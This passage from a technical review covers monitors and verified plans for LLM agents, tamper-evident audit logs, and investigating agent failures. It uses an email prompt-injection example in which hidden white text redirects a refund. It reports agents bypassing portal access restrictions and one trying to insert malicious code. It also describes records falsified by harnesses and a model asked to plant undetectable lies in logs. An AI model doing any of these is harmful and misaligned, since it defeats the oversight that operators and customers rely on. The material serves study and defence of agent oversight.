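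Agents also failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of the cases where the verifier blocked a call. In one successful case, the verifier blocked a flight change because the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity. The agent asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, then completed the task safely. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completion only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further had no effect.

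### Why the two studies are hard to compare

The studies differ in almost every respect that could explain their results.

| | SOTERIA | The verifier tax study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four commercial models | Two open models with 9 and 20 billion parameters |
| What judges a call | Ordinary code that evaluates formulas | The same language model that proposed the call |
| After repeated refusals | The call stays blocked | The third refused call goes through |
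| Help after a block | The remaining steps of the plan | The verifier's objection |
| What counts as a violation | Breaking one of the study's formulas | Acting without authentication or consent, or using invented data |
| Safe completion without the safeguard, airline and retail | 20.2% to 52.0% | 0.0% to 2.6% |

The same run could pass in one study and fail in the other. SOTERIA's retail specifications require an agent to have looked up the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before it changes an order, but they do not require those details to come from the customer. A lookup of "John Doe" would therefore satisfy SOTERIA's authentication rule, while Sah and colleagues count it as a violation.

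Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), falls between the two designs. An SMT solver checks each call as the model generates it, but there is no verified plan. If a call would break a rule, the model generates another. Conformance to the rules was 100% with Agent-C and 82.27% for the same agents with AgentSpec. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-5's task completion also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%. Reddy and colleagues' gates for airline tasks also increased the number of successful runs.

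These results suggest that blocking calls with ordinary code doesn't have to make an agent less useful. They don't show whether SOTERIA's advantage over the verifier tax study comes from better models, a more reliable monitor, the verified plan or a narrower definition of a violation. To find out, researchers would need to test the same models on the same tasks with a monitor alone, a plan alone and both together. Someone who didn't write the specifications should also decide what counts as a violation.

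### Plans that come with a proof

In SOTERIA, the model writes a plan and Dafny searches for the proof. Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer who helped create C#, wants the model to supply the proof too. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), he summarises the process as "generate, verify, then execute". The idea resembles proof-carrying code, which researchers developed in the 1990s so that a computer could check an untrusted program's proof before running the program.

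In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) compares this to Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. The company does not need to trust the model, because an independent checker rejects false proofs. If a plan has no valid proof, the harness discards it and asks for another.

One of Meijer's examples is a chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar. The dealer's rules define which combinations of car model and price are permitted, and the agent's plan defines which deals it could make. The plan is safe if all of those deals are permitted. Meijer's version uses an SMT solver to check this. The dealer must first write its prices and limits as formal rules, which risks translation errors.

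AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on another of Meijer's talks, gives a small example in Lean. A plan can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer. The rules for proving "no deletion" cover reading and finishing but not deleting. A model can prove that a plan to count a file's characters is safe, whatever the file contains. It can write a plan that deletes the file but can never prove that plan safe. A proof of safety doesn't show that the agent is allowed to read that file, and it would be worthless if the program that carries out the plan secretly deleted files.

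An absurd plan can also have a valid proof if the specification leaves something out. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a plan that deletes every text file. The plan satisfies a specification that requires only that those two files be gone afterwards. A frame condition, which defines what must stay the same, would rule the plan out. The travel company would similarly have to specify that cancelling booking 4471 leaves every other booking unchanged.

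In SOTERIA's airline results, planning after every message made a task several times more expensive, which casts doubt on Meijer's argument that discarding plans costs nothing because models can produce new ones cheaply. But the results support his expectation that writing a plan helps an agent do its work, an effect he said nobody had formally measured. Writing a plan without verifying it raised the share of tasks completed without violations from 34% to 44% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 28% to 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. These gains could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks.

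He accepts that some checks have to wait until the plan runs. Java, for example, verifies much of a program before it starts, but checks that a position in a list exists when the running program tries to use it.

### Long and open-ended plans

A model checker can run out of time or memory on a long plan because the number of possible paths may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Thirty steps with two outcomes each give more than a billion paths. Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and found no study that model-checked the hundreds of actions that realistic programming tasks can need. Fixed workflows are easier to check. One tool checks workflows with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but a developer has to define the whole workflow in advance.

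SOTERIA combines what is known where paths meet, which avoids listing every path. The combined formulas may still be too hard for the solver, so the tests limited Dafny to ten seconds per state. A simple monitor scales better because its work per call doesn't have to grow with the length of the plan.

Planning is harder still when the next step depends on text that nobody has read yet. SOTERIA helps by making a new plan after each customer message, but each proof starts with an empty log and covers only one plan, so the monitor has to enforce rules that span several messages.

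A plan can also leave a choice to the model and specify a condition the choice must meet. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the model selects flights, and ordinary code checks that each has enough seats for the passengers. The code cannot check whether the customer would like the flights.

The travel company could therefore verify only the part of its agent's work that moves money or releases seats. Cancelling and refunding a booking would be a fixed sub-plan, and the agent could answer questions freely before and after it. The monitor would still check every call, including those outside the sub-plan. Dantas and colleagues recommend research on verifying only the critical parts of a plan, but note that nobody has demonstrated this approach at scale.

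### How certain the evidence is

In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine claims about specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They adapted GRADE, a system from medicine that rates certainty on four levels. Each claim started at "high" and dropped one level for each weakness in its evidence: flawed studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, or too little data.

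Seven of the nine claims were rated "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance in restricted settings. The other two claims, that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety test and that models usually write grammatically valid temporal logic, were rated "moderate". No independent team had replicated any of the nine across several sites.

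The survey has weaknesses too. A single reviewer selected the studies and extracted the data. Three people later checked the selection and found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. All three also judged three of the included papers irrelevant.

The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before SOTERIA appeared. By the same criteria, the rating for SOTERIA's success rates would drop at least two levels, to "low" at best, because they come from a single study in simulated settings.

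These grades apply only to the measured percentages. It follows logically that a correct monitor enforces a safety rule if it sees every call. It is much less certain whether the rules express the company's policy and how many tasks an agent can complete under them. The company can measure both on its own bookings if someone who did not write the rules checks a sample of the runs, including those the monitor passed.

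## Keeping a log that others can check

Someone who checks a sample of the agent's runs needs a record of each one. The harness usually writes that record, and the company that runs the harness usually keeps it. If a customer or a card company disputes a refund, the travel company can offer only its own account as evidence.

### What an entry has to hold

Suppose the company had not yet added the card check to its monitor, so the planted line worked. The agent cancelled booking 5120, and $180 went to a stranger's card. A useful log entry for the refund might contain the following.

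| Field | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Time and position | 14:02:31, third entry of the run |
| Identities | The service agent, acting on email 88213, to the payments agent |
| Context | A hash (a short fingerprint) of everything the model had read, with the source of each part |
| Proposed call | Refund $180 on booking 5120 to the card ending 7702 |
| Decision | Allowed under version 12 of the rules, no approval needed |
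| Call that ran | The same |
| Result | Completed, with a receipt number |
| Versions | The model, the harness and each tool |

The rule version explains why the call passed, since version 12 had no card check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for its own logging system. The system records the proposed call separately from the call that ran, because the two can differ. It leaves out the model's reasoning because the reasoning varies between model versions, logging it can raise privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid logging it.

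A hash of the context lets an auditor confirm that a stored email is exactly what the model read, but a lost email can't be recovered from the hash, so the company also has to keep the text, within the limits of privacy law. A harness like Codex only adds to the end of the conversation, so the log can store each new item once, along with a hash of the whole context at every step. When the harness shortens a long conversation, the log also needs the shortened version.

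A log entry can be useless if it omits the details needed to check what the agent did. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data it returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many entries there are. The travel company can therefore check in advance that its entries hold every field its four rules depend on.

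The log also needs to include blocked calls. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent sends an email with a person's approval, but the log omits an earlier version that a policy check had blocked. An auditor then can't tell whether the email was routine or a second attempt to get around the rule.

### Complete, true and unaltered

A log is complete if every relevant event has an entry, true if each entry matches what happened, and unaltered if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. Suppose an agent sends a refund to a card other than the one on file. The log is incomplete if the harness writes no entry for the refund, false if the harness records that the money went to the card on file, and altered if the harness records the correct card number but an employee later edits it.

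Most technical protection guards only against alteration. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A harness that writes a false entry can still sign it, so even the highest level does not guarantee that entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach it but cannot detect actions that bypass it.

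### Files that Copilot read without a trace

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, kept an incomplete audit log for at least several weeks in 2025 and probably for much longer. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* is a first-hand account from Pistachio, the security company whose technology chief, Zack Korman, reported the problem. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still returned the summary, but the audit entry was empty. An employee could have read confidential files this way before leaving for a competitor. Korman found the gap by accident on 4 July while testing something else, so ordinary users may have triggered it too.

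Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records no specific harm, though harm from unlogged access would be hard to find. Most of what is known about Microsoft's side comes from Korman's account of the correspondence.

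By design, the audit log lists such access as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user. When that entry was empty, the log apparently contained no other record of the access.

A separate gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One removed an agent's login requirement, and another switched off the logging of its conversations. Microsoft fixed the logging for all four by October 2025, but by November it had become unreliable again for two of them. It was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

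Datadog found these gaps by carrying out each documented action, waiting a day and comparing its own list with the log. The travel company can do the same every week with a few test bookings. This would catch a type of action that is never logged, but probably not a single refund missing from the log.

### A hash chain over four entries

Alteration is easier to detect than omission. In a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it, so that a change to one entry no longer fits the next. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and its designers meant it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, its hash is

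*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The run with the planted refund might produce this chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read email 88213 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Cancelled booking 5120 | 7c1e | b35a |
| 3 | Refunded $180 to the card ending 7702 | b35a | 41d9 |
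| 4 | Sent the customer a confirmation | 41d9 | e806 |

Suppose an employee tries to hide the mistake by changing 7702 in entry 3 to the number of the card on file. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 3 now gets, say, 9f02. Entry 4 still holds the original hash, 41d9, so the auditor knows someone has changed either entry 3 or the hash stored in entry 4.

The employee could instead delete entries 3 and 4. The remaining two still form a valid chain, and the log seems to end after the cancellation. Or the employee could change the card number and recalculate the hashes of entries 3 and 4. This takes only a moment because the hash function is public, and the rewritten chain is as consistent as the original.

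Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the simplest kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine. It missed the change to the last event, because no later event holds its hash.

The employee's two better tricks, shortening the log and rewriting it, both change its ending, which was originally e806. An auditor who had noted e806 beforehand would detect either change.

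### Checkpoints and outside witnesses

A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's state at a given size, such as "four entries, ending in e806". The company signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that signing commits the signer and makes misbehaviour undeniable. If the company later produces a different four-entry log, anyone who kept the checkpoint can use the company's signature to prove that the log has changed.

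Checkpoints work as a safeguard only if someone other than the log's operator has a copy. A company that keeps its checkpoints to itself can discard an old one and sign a replacement. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, therefore includes a witness, a party other than the operator. The witness receives each checkpoint, verifies that it is consistent with the earlier ones, and keeps or countersigns it.

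The company could still keep two internally consistent logs, one for the card company and one for its auditor. This is called a split view, and it can't be detected by examining only one of the logs. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the hash chain detected none of the ten split histories, while comparison with a published checkpoint detected all ten. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, a reader can guard against split views by requiring countersignatures from a set number of witnesses. One countersignature is not enough, because it shows only that this witness has not been presented with a split view, as someone pointed out in a 2022 message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project.

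An intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint without being noticed. At one event a second and one checkpoint per 100 events, that is at most about the last 100 seconds of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. At the prices they assumed, checkpointing 100,000 events at that interval would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that can agree in advance on a witness or a timestamping service may find that option simpler and cheaper than a blockchain.

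A witness of this kind handles only hashes. It can help show that nobody has rewritten the travel company's log, but it cannot check whether entry 3 was true when the harness wrote it. A checkpoint also cannot restore a log that the company has lost.

### One entry in a million

To prove with a hash chain that entry 3 is in the log, the company would have to hand over every later entry, or at least its hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

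- left = H(*a* ‖ *b*)
- right = H(*c* ‖ *d*)
- root = H(left ‖ right)

The checkpoint now contains the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, *d* and "left". The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get "right", combines that with "left" and compares the result with the signed root. The auditor learns nothing about the other customers' entries.

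Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, which matches the figure in the manual for Quipu-Log, a logging program.

A consistency proof uses the same tree to show that an older log is the beginning of a newer one, so a witness can check a new checkpoint without receiving the entries. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, require an untrusted logger to be able to prove both that an event is still present and that the log agrees with its earlier versions. *RFC 9162*, an IETF standard for public logs of website certificates, lets a client request the two proofs together.

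Neither proof can show that something is absent. The company can prove that a $180 refund is in its log, but that doesn't rule out another refund the harness never logged.

### Valid seals on false records

How much this matters depends on whether harnesses write complete and true records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding agents. They first examined 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None had one, because in all 16 the harness was the only writer. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the program calculated over its own log, and the other 13 had neither feature.

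A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company repeated the work, gave the same verdict for 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that passed. No person checked a sample of these verdicts. Claude Code is not on the list because its source code is not public.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a claim that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, as they were bound to, because the harness calculated the hashes after writing the false records.

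They also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and omits both the reply and the rejection from the record it saves. When unmodified SWE-agent ran GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived in a reply with several calls, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept.

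The absence of those 35 calls hides what the model tried to do, but nothing the agent did to a file, since SWE-agent rejected them. If the travel company's harness behaved this way, the log could omit failed attempts at a fraudulent refund, which David C recommends looking for as an early warning. The problem also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, only four of SWE-agent's 28 records had gaps or mislabelled text that could mislead a reader. Across all five harnesses and three models in the study, 33 of 365 untouched records could mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

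### What careful readers miss

An experienced reader might notice that something was wrong with a record. Dai and colleagues tested this with three language models and a panel of people. The readers had to say what fault the coding agent had been working on and whether anyone had altered the record. For the second question, the researchers took 115 records and made a copy of each with one passage removed, reworded or added.

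| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Records are clearly useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when given only the finished code. But the models missed many alterations to the records, and Gemini caught more of them only by also suspecting two in five genuine records. The researchers had refined the alterations until a model comparing the original and altered copies side by side could not reliably tell which was altered, so cruder alterations would presumably be easier to spot.

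Missing text was especially hard to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude called seven of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected eight of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented text was easier to detect, and Claude flagged all 14 records with the false claim about the tests when asked directly. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false claim in all 14 as the agent's own report.

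The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote supporting passages for each answer and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words supported it. A program then checked who wrote each passage. The share of quotations that the models marked as having such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share the program found. A travel company that uses a language model to review its refund logs should therefore not rely on the model's own rating of how well supported its findings are.

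### Comparing the log with a second writer's record

Dai and colleagues' solution is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. The harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, so the second writer records at both points. It logs every request to the model and every reply, as well as every process that starts, how it ends, and every file that changes.

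A program then compares the two records in both directions to find text the harness left out, which appears only in the second writer's record, and text the harness invented or reworded, which appears only in its own. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to divide the file into comparable pieces, plus exceptions for text that a harness legitimately adds. The rest took about 230 lines of code.

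| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged for invented text |
|---|---|---|
| aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The results with GPT-5.5 are the most convincing, because the researchers fixed every rule and exception before those runs. With DeepSeek, they wrote some exceptions after reading the records, and without those exceptions the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. When the researchers compared the 84 records with the second writer's account of a different task, the program flagged all of them, so the perfect score on those records doesn't come from rules too loose to catch anything.

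On 15 of the 84, the search for missing text found only tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. Nobody would have found that fault from the harness's records alone.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the second writer's record and asked it to add an undetectable lie to each of 50 records. It tried again on another 50 after they had changed the check. None of its 65 attempts with new wording succeeded, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence got past the original check, which tests only whether the sentence occurred at some point. At the travel company, a harness could copy a genuine "refund approved" from one booking to another in the same run. A one-line correction, which lets each genuine sentence count only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

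Giving a reader the second record does not replace the comparison. In the main runs, the rate at which models named the fault changed by two points or less when they had the second record. Dai and colleagues did not test whether it helped the models find alterations.

### Where to put a second writer, and whom it makes one trust

For the travel company, the processes and files of a coding agent matter less than bookings, payments and emails. It could combine several records.

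| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it misses | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logging program between the harness and the model | What the model received and proposed | What the tools really did | Whoever runs that program |
| The model provider's stored copy | The same | The same | The provider |
| The payment system's own log | The amount and card of each refund | Why the agent asked for it | Whoever runs the payment system |
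| The mail server's log | Which emails arrived and left | What the model made of them | Whoever runs the mail server |

A log that records only the model's traffic can contain false information. Suppose the harness sends the refund to one card but reports another to both the model and the log. The log would match what the model was told, and only the payment system's record would show the discrepancy. Dai and colleagues built an equivalent case, in which the harness reported a failed software test as passed. The record of how each process had ended exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without one.

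The harness could also invent a customer's email and put it into the context. The program that compares records does not check the prompts a harness writes, so someone would have to check the mail server's log to find that no such email arrived. The result of the last tool call in a run is also hard to check, because the harness may never send it back to the model. In the coding tests, the second writer had information only on whether the process behind such a result had succeeded. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was in a final tool result.

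Even a perfect copy of the traffic shows only what the model wrote, which may be false. If the model writes that a customer confirmed her identity, both records will contain that statement whether or not she did.

The guarantee holds only if the harness cannot edit the second record or contact the model by another route. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues enforced this by giving each writer a separate database account and blocking every network connection except the one through the logging program. No connection outside that program succeeded. The travel company would need a similar restriction on payments, since a refund made through an unmonitored tool would appear in neither log.

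If the travel company runs the second writer itself, it can rewrite both records, so comparing them proves little to a customer who suspects the company. A copy held by an outsider, such as the model provider, helps. In the runs with three harnesses, the provider's copies of all 708 calls were identical to the second writer's. In the later runs with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so the company should test whether it can retrieve them before it relies on them. Where no outsider has a copy, Dai and colleagues claim only that the comparison checks whether records under the operator's control are consistent.

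Another possibility, which Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest for future work, is to run the program through which all tool calls pass in protected hardware that certifies which code is running. An outsider could then confirm that the program was the published version, with its logging intact, but would have to trust the hardware's keys instead of the operator. Neither team tested a customer-service agent. Dai and colleagues used 14 coding tasks with a seven-minute limit, so a log of refunds would need new comparison rules and its own trial.

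### What logging costs

Hashing and storing an entry takes very little time. The Agent Flight Recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds per event, and each event used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing and signing a checkpoint. In practice, it could send the checkpoint in the background. These figures are for synthetic events on a single computer.

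The logging program that Dai and colleagues placed in front of the model added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. Nian and colleagues report a longer delay for Aegis, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call and 23.1 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1%. But Aegis does much more than logging. It intercepts each call, scans its arguments, applies the rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. A customer would not notice either delay, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

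The second writer stored 2.78 times as much data as the harness's own record, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the second writer kept every version. Storing each piece only once would have reduced this to 1.08 times.

If the travel company handles 10,000 emails a day with five log entries each, the 50,000 entries take up about 26 megabytes at 512 bytes each. The emails and tool results that the hashes refer to take up additional space. Publishing a checkpoint for every 100 entries would cost a little over a dollar a day at the lower of the two blockchain prices. Maintenance probably costs more, because someone has to revise and retest the comparison rules whenever a new version of the harness changes the format of its records.

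## Investigating an incident from the log

Three weeks after the agent cancelled booking 5120, a bank asks the travel company to return the $180 because the holder of the card that paid for the ticket says she never bought it. The company's accounts show a refund, but the money went to the card ending 7702. To explain why, an investigator has the four log entries, the text behind them and the payment system's record, which she can compare with what the harness logged.

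### Limiting the damage

She should stop further losses before investigating the first one. She switches off the refund tool, cancels any refunds still in the queue, replaces the agent's credentials and searches for other payments to card 7702. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026) advises companies to test such a procedure in advance. She also copies the log, the stored emails and the current settings, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations in its Cybersecurity Framework to find an incident's root cause and to preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect about it.

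A log can't undo a refund. Entry 3 records the amount, the card and a receipt number, which may help the payment provider attempt a recall, but the attacker may already have spent the money. The company may also have resold the seat, and it can't unsend an email. A log helps with such actions only if someone reads it before the actions take effect. The company could hold each refund for a day, which would give staff time to notice a mismatched card.

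Goli describes two incidents that show how much the time to discovery can vary. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received no notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later. In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

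### Tracing the refund back to an email

The investigator works backwards from the harmful effect. She searches for the number of card 7702 in everything the model had read. The booking record has a different card, but the number appears in white type in the body of email 88213. The stored email matches the hash in the log. Entry 3 shows that the refund passed version 12 of the rules, which had no card check.

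Tracing is harder when several agents are involved. If the company had logged only the payments agent, the trail would end at a well-formed request from another trusted agent. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

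The next task is to find the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Limiting the definition to mistakes excludes the many harmless steps that also had to happen for the refund to go wrong.

| Entry | A different choice | Would it have prevented the loss? | Was the original choice a mistake? |
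|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read email 88213 | Leave it unread | Yes | No, reading email is the agent's job |
| 2. Cancelled booking 5120 | Refuse | Yes | No, the sender held an unflown booking |
| 3. Refunded $180 to card 7702 | Use the card on file | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Sent a confirmation | Send nothing | No | No |

Entry 3 is the decisive step under this definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error but missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. By this approach, the travel company would blame the payments agent if comparing cards was part of that agent's job.

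Neither definition identifies the missing rule, which is the cause the company can most easily remove. Somebody wrote version 12 without it before the run began, so the omission isn't a step in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that the search for a single responsible step is often ill-posed. It is more useful for the company to list every place where a reasonable change would have stopped the refund.

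### Testing the explanation by replay

The investigator suspects that the white line led the model to choose the wrong card. To test this, she restores the context as it stood before entry 3 and lets the model choose again, with the refund tool disconnected so that no money moves. She does this repeatedly, both with the line in place and with only that line removed.

If the model picked card 7702 in 14 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the line influenced the choice. If it picked the card in only one of the 20 runs with the line and in none without it, she would need many more runs, because a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

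Replaying the ordinary code is simpler. Given the same inputs, version 12 of the rules should allow the refund every time, and a new version with a card check should block it every time. She can also run the new version on all past refunds and list the others it would have blocked.

Replaying the model may give a different result from the original run for several reasons.

- **The model** chooses its words partly at random, and its provider may have updated or withdrawn the version that made the decision.
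- **The tools** reflect the present. Booking 5120 is now cancelled, so a fresh lookup would not return what the agent saw.
- **Web pages** change, and an attacker may delete planted text once it has worked.
- **The harness** may have a new version that words its instructions differently or shortens long conversations at another point.

The investigator can avoid most of these differences by feeding the model the recorded tool results instead of live ones. This works until the model makes a call that the original run didn't, because the log has no result for it. She then has to answer the call using a database backup from the time of the original run, or end the replay.

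Replay has so far improved automated investigation only modestly. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs and kept a working copy of each system. Their investigating agent first read the full record and proposed suspect steps, then reran the system from those steps with changes. With the correct answer to the task available, it identified the decisive step in 33.3% of runs, compared with 30.3% from reading alone, a difference of about seven runs. Without the correct answer, replay raised the rate from 26.1% to 27.6%. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes another method, REFLECT, which tests each suspected cause by applying a patch for it and replaying the run.

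### How often models and people find the right step

Zhang and colleagues began the systematic study of this task with Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. The set contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 runs by hand-built teams, averaging 51.6 steps.

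Accuracy has since improved, though mostly on short runs. These are some of the best results of 2026.

| Study and test | Runs | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, automatically assembled teams | 125 | No | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, hand-built teams | 58 | No | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| CoLFA, all of Who&When | 184 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
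| CoLFA, LongRCA | 1,140 | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | 220 | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first two rows come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method is much like the investigator's. One model turns the log into a graph, with an arrow wherever a later action inherited something faulty from an earlier one. A second model starts at the visible problem and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the original log that the error was already there.

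With Claude Opus 5, the graph method found the exact step in eleven more of the 125 short runs than the same model did by reading the raw log. It came within three steps in 84% of the short runs, but that is a loose standard because a seven-step window covers most of a run that averages 8.7 steps.

Long runs are closer to what a busy company's log would contain. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tests a method on LongRCA, whose runs average 156 steps. Ordinary code starts from the final result and selects earlier steps by following handoffs between agents and distinctive text that recurs, such as an identification number. A model then reads the selected steps and a short overview of the rest. The method found the exact step in 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. The next most accurate method found the exact step in 21.8% and used almost ten times as many tokens.

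The way a log presents a run also affects how well a model reads it. When Luo and colleagues gave the same model the full text of every step, its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3%. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the short runs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%.

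Missing information does more harm. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs and the system description from their records, leaving only the agents' outputs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, because it records only outputs.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than explaining the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of runs by hand-built teams of agents, but the step at fault in 6.9%. An investigator who stops after identifying the agent might change the wrong instruction or rule.

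People do not always agree on the step either. Chen and colleagues' annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators reached 0.91 on a comparable scale for runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Some model answers marked wrong on long runs may therefore be defensible readings of the log.

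### Scores that come from clues in the test

High scores also appear in this field, but some mean very little. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, replays the successful beginning of a run exactly and then injects an error, so the location of the fault is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum.

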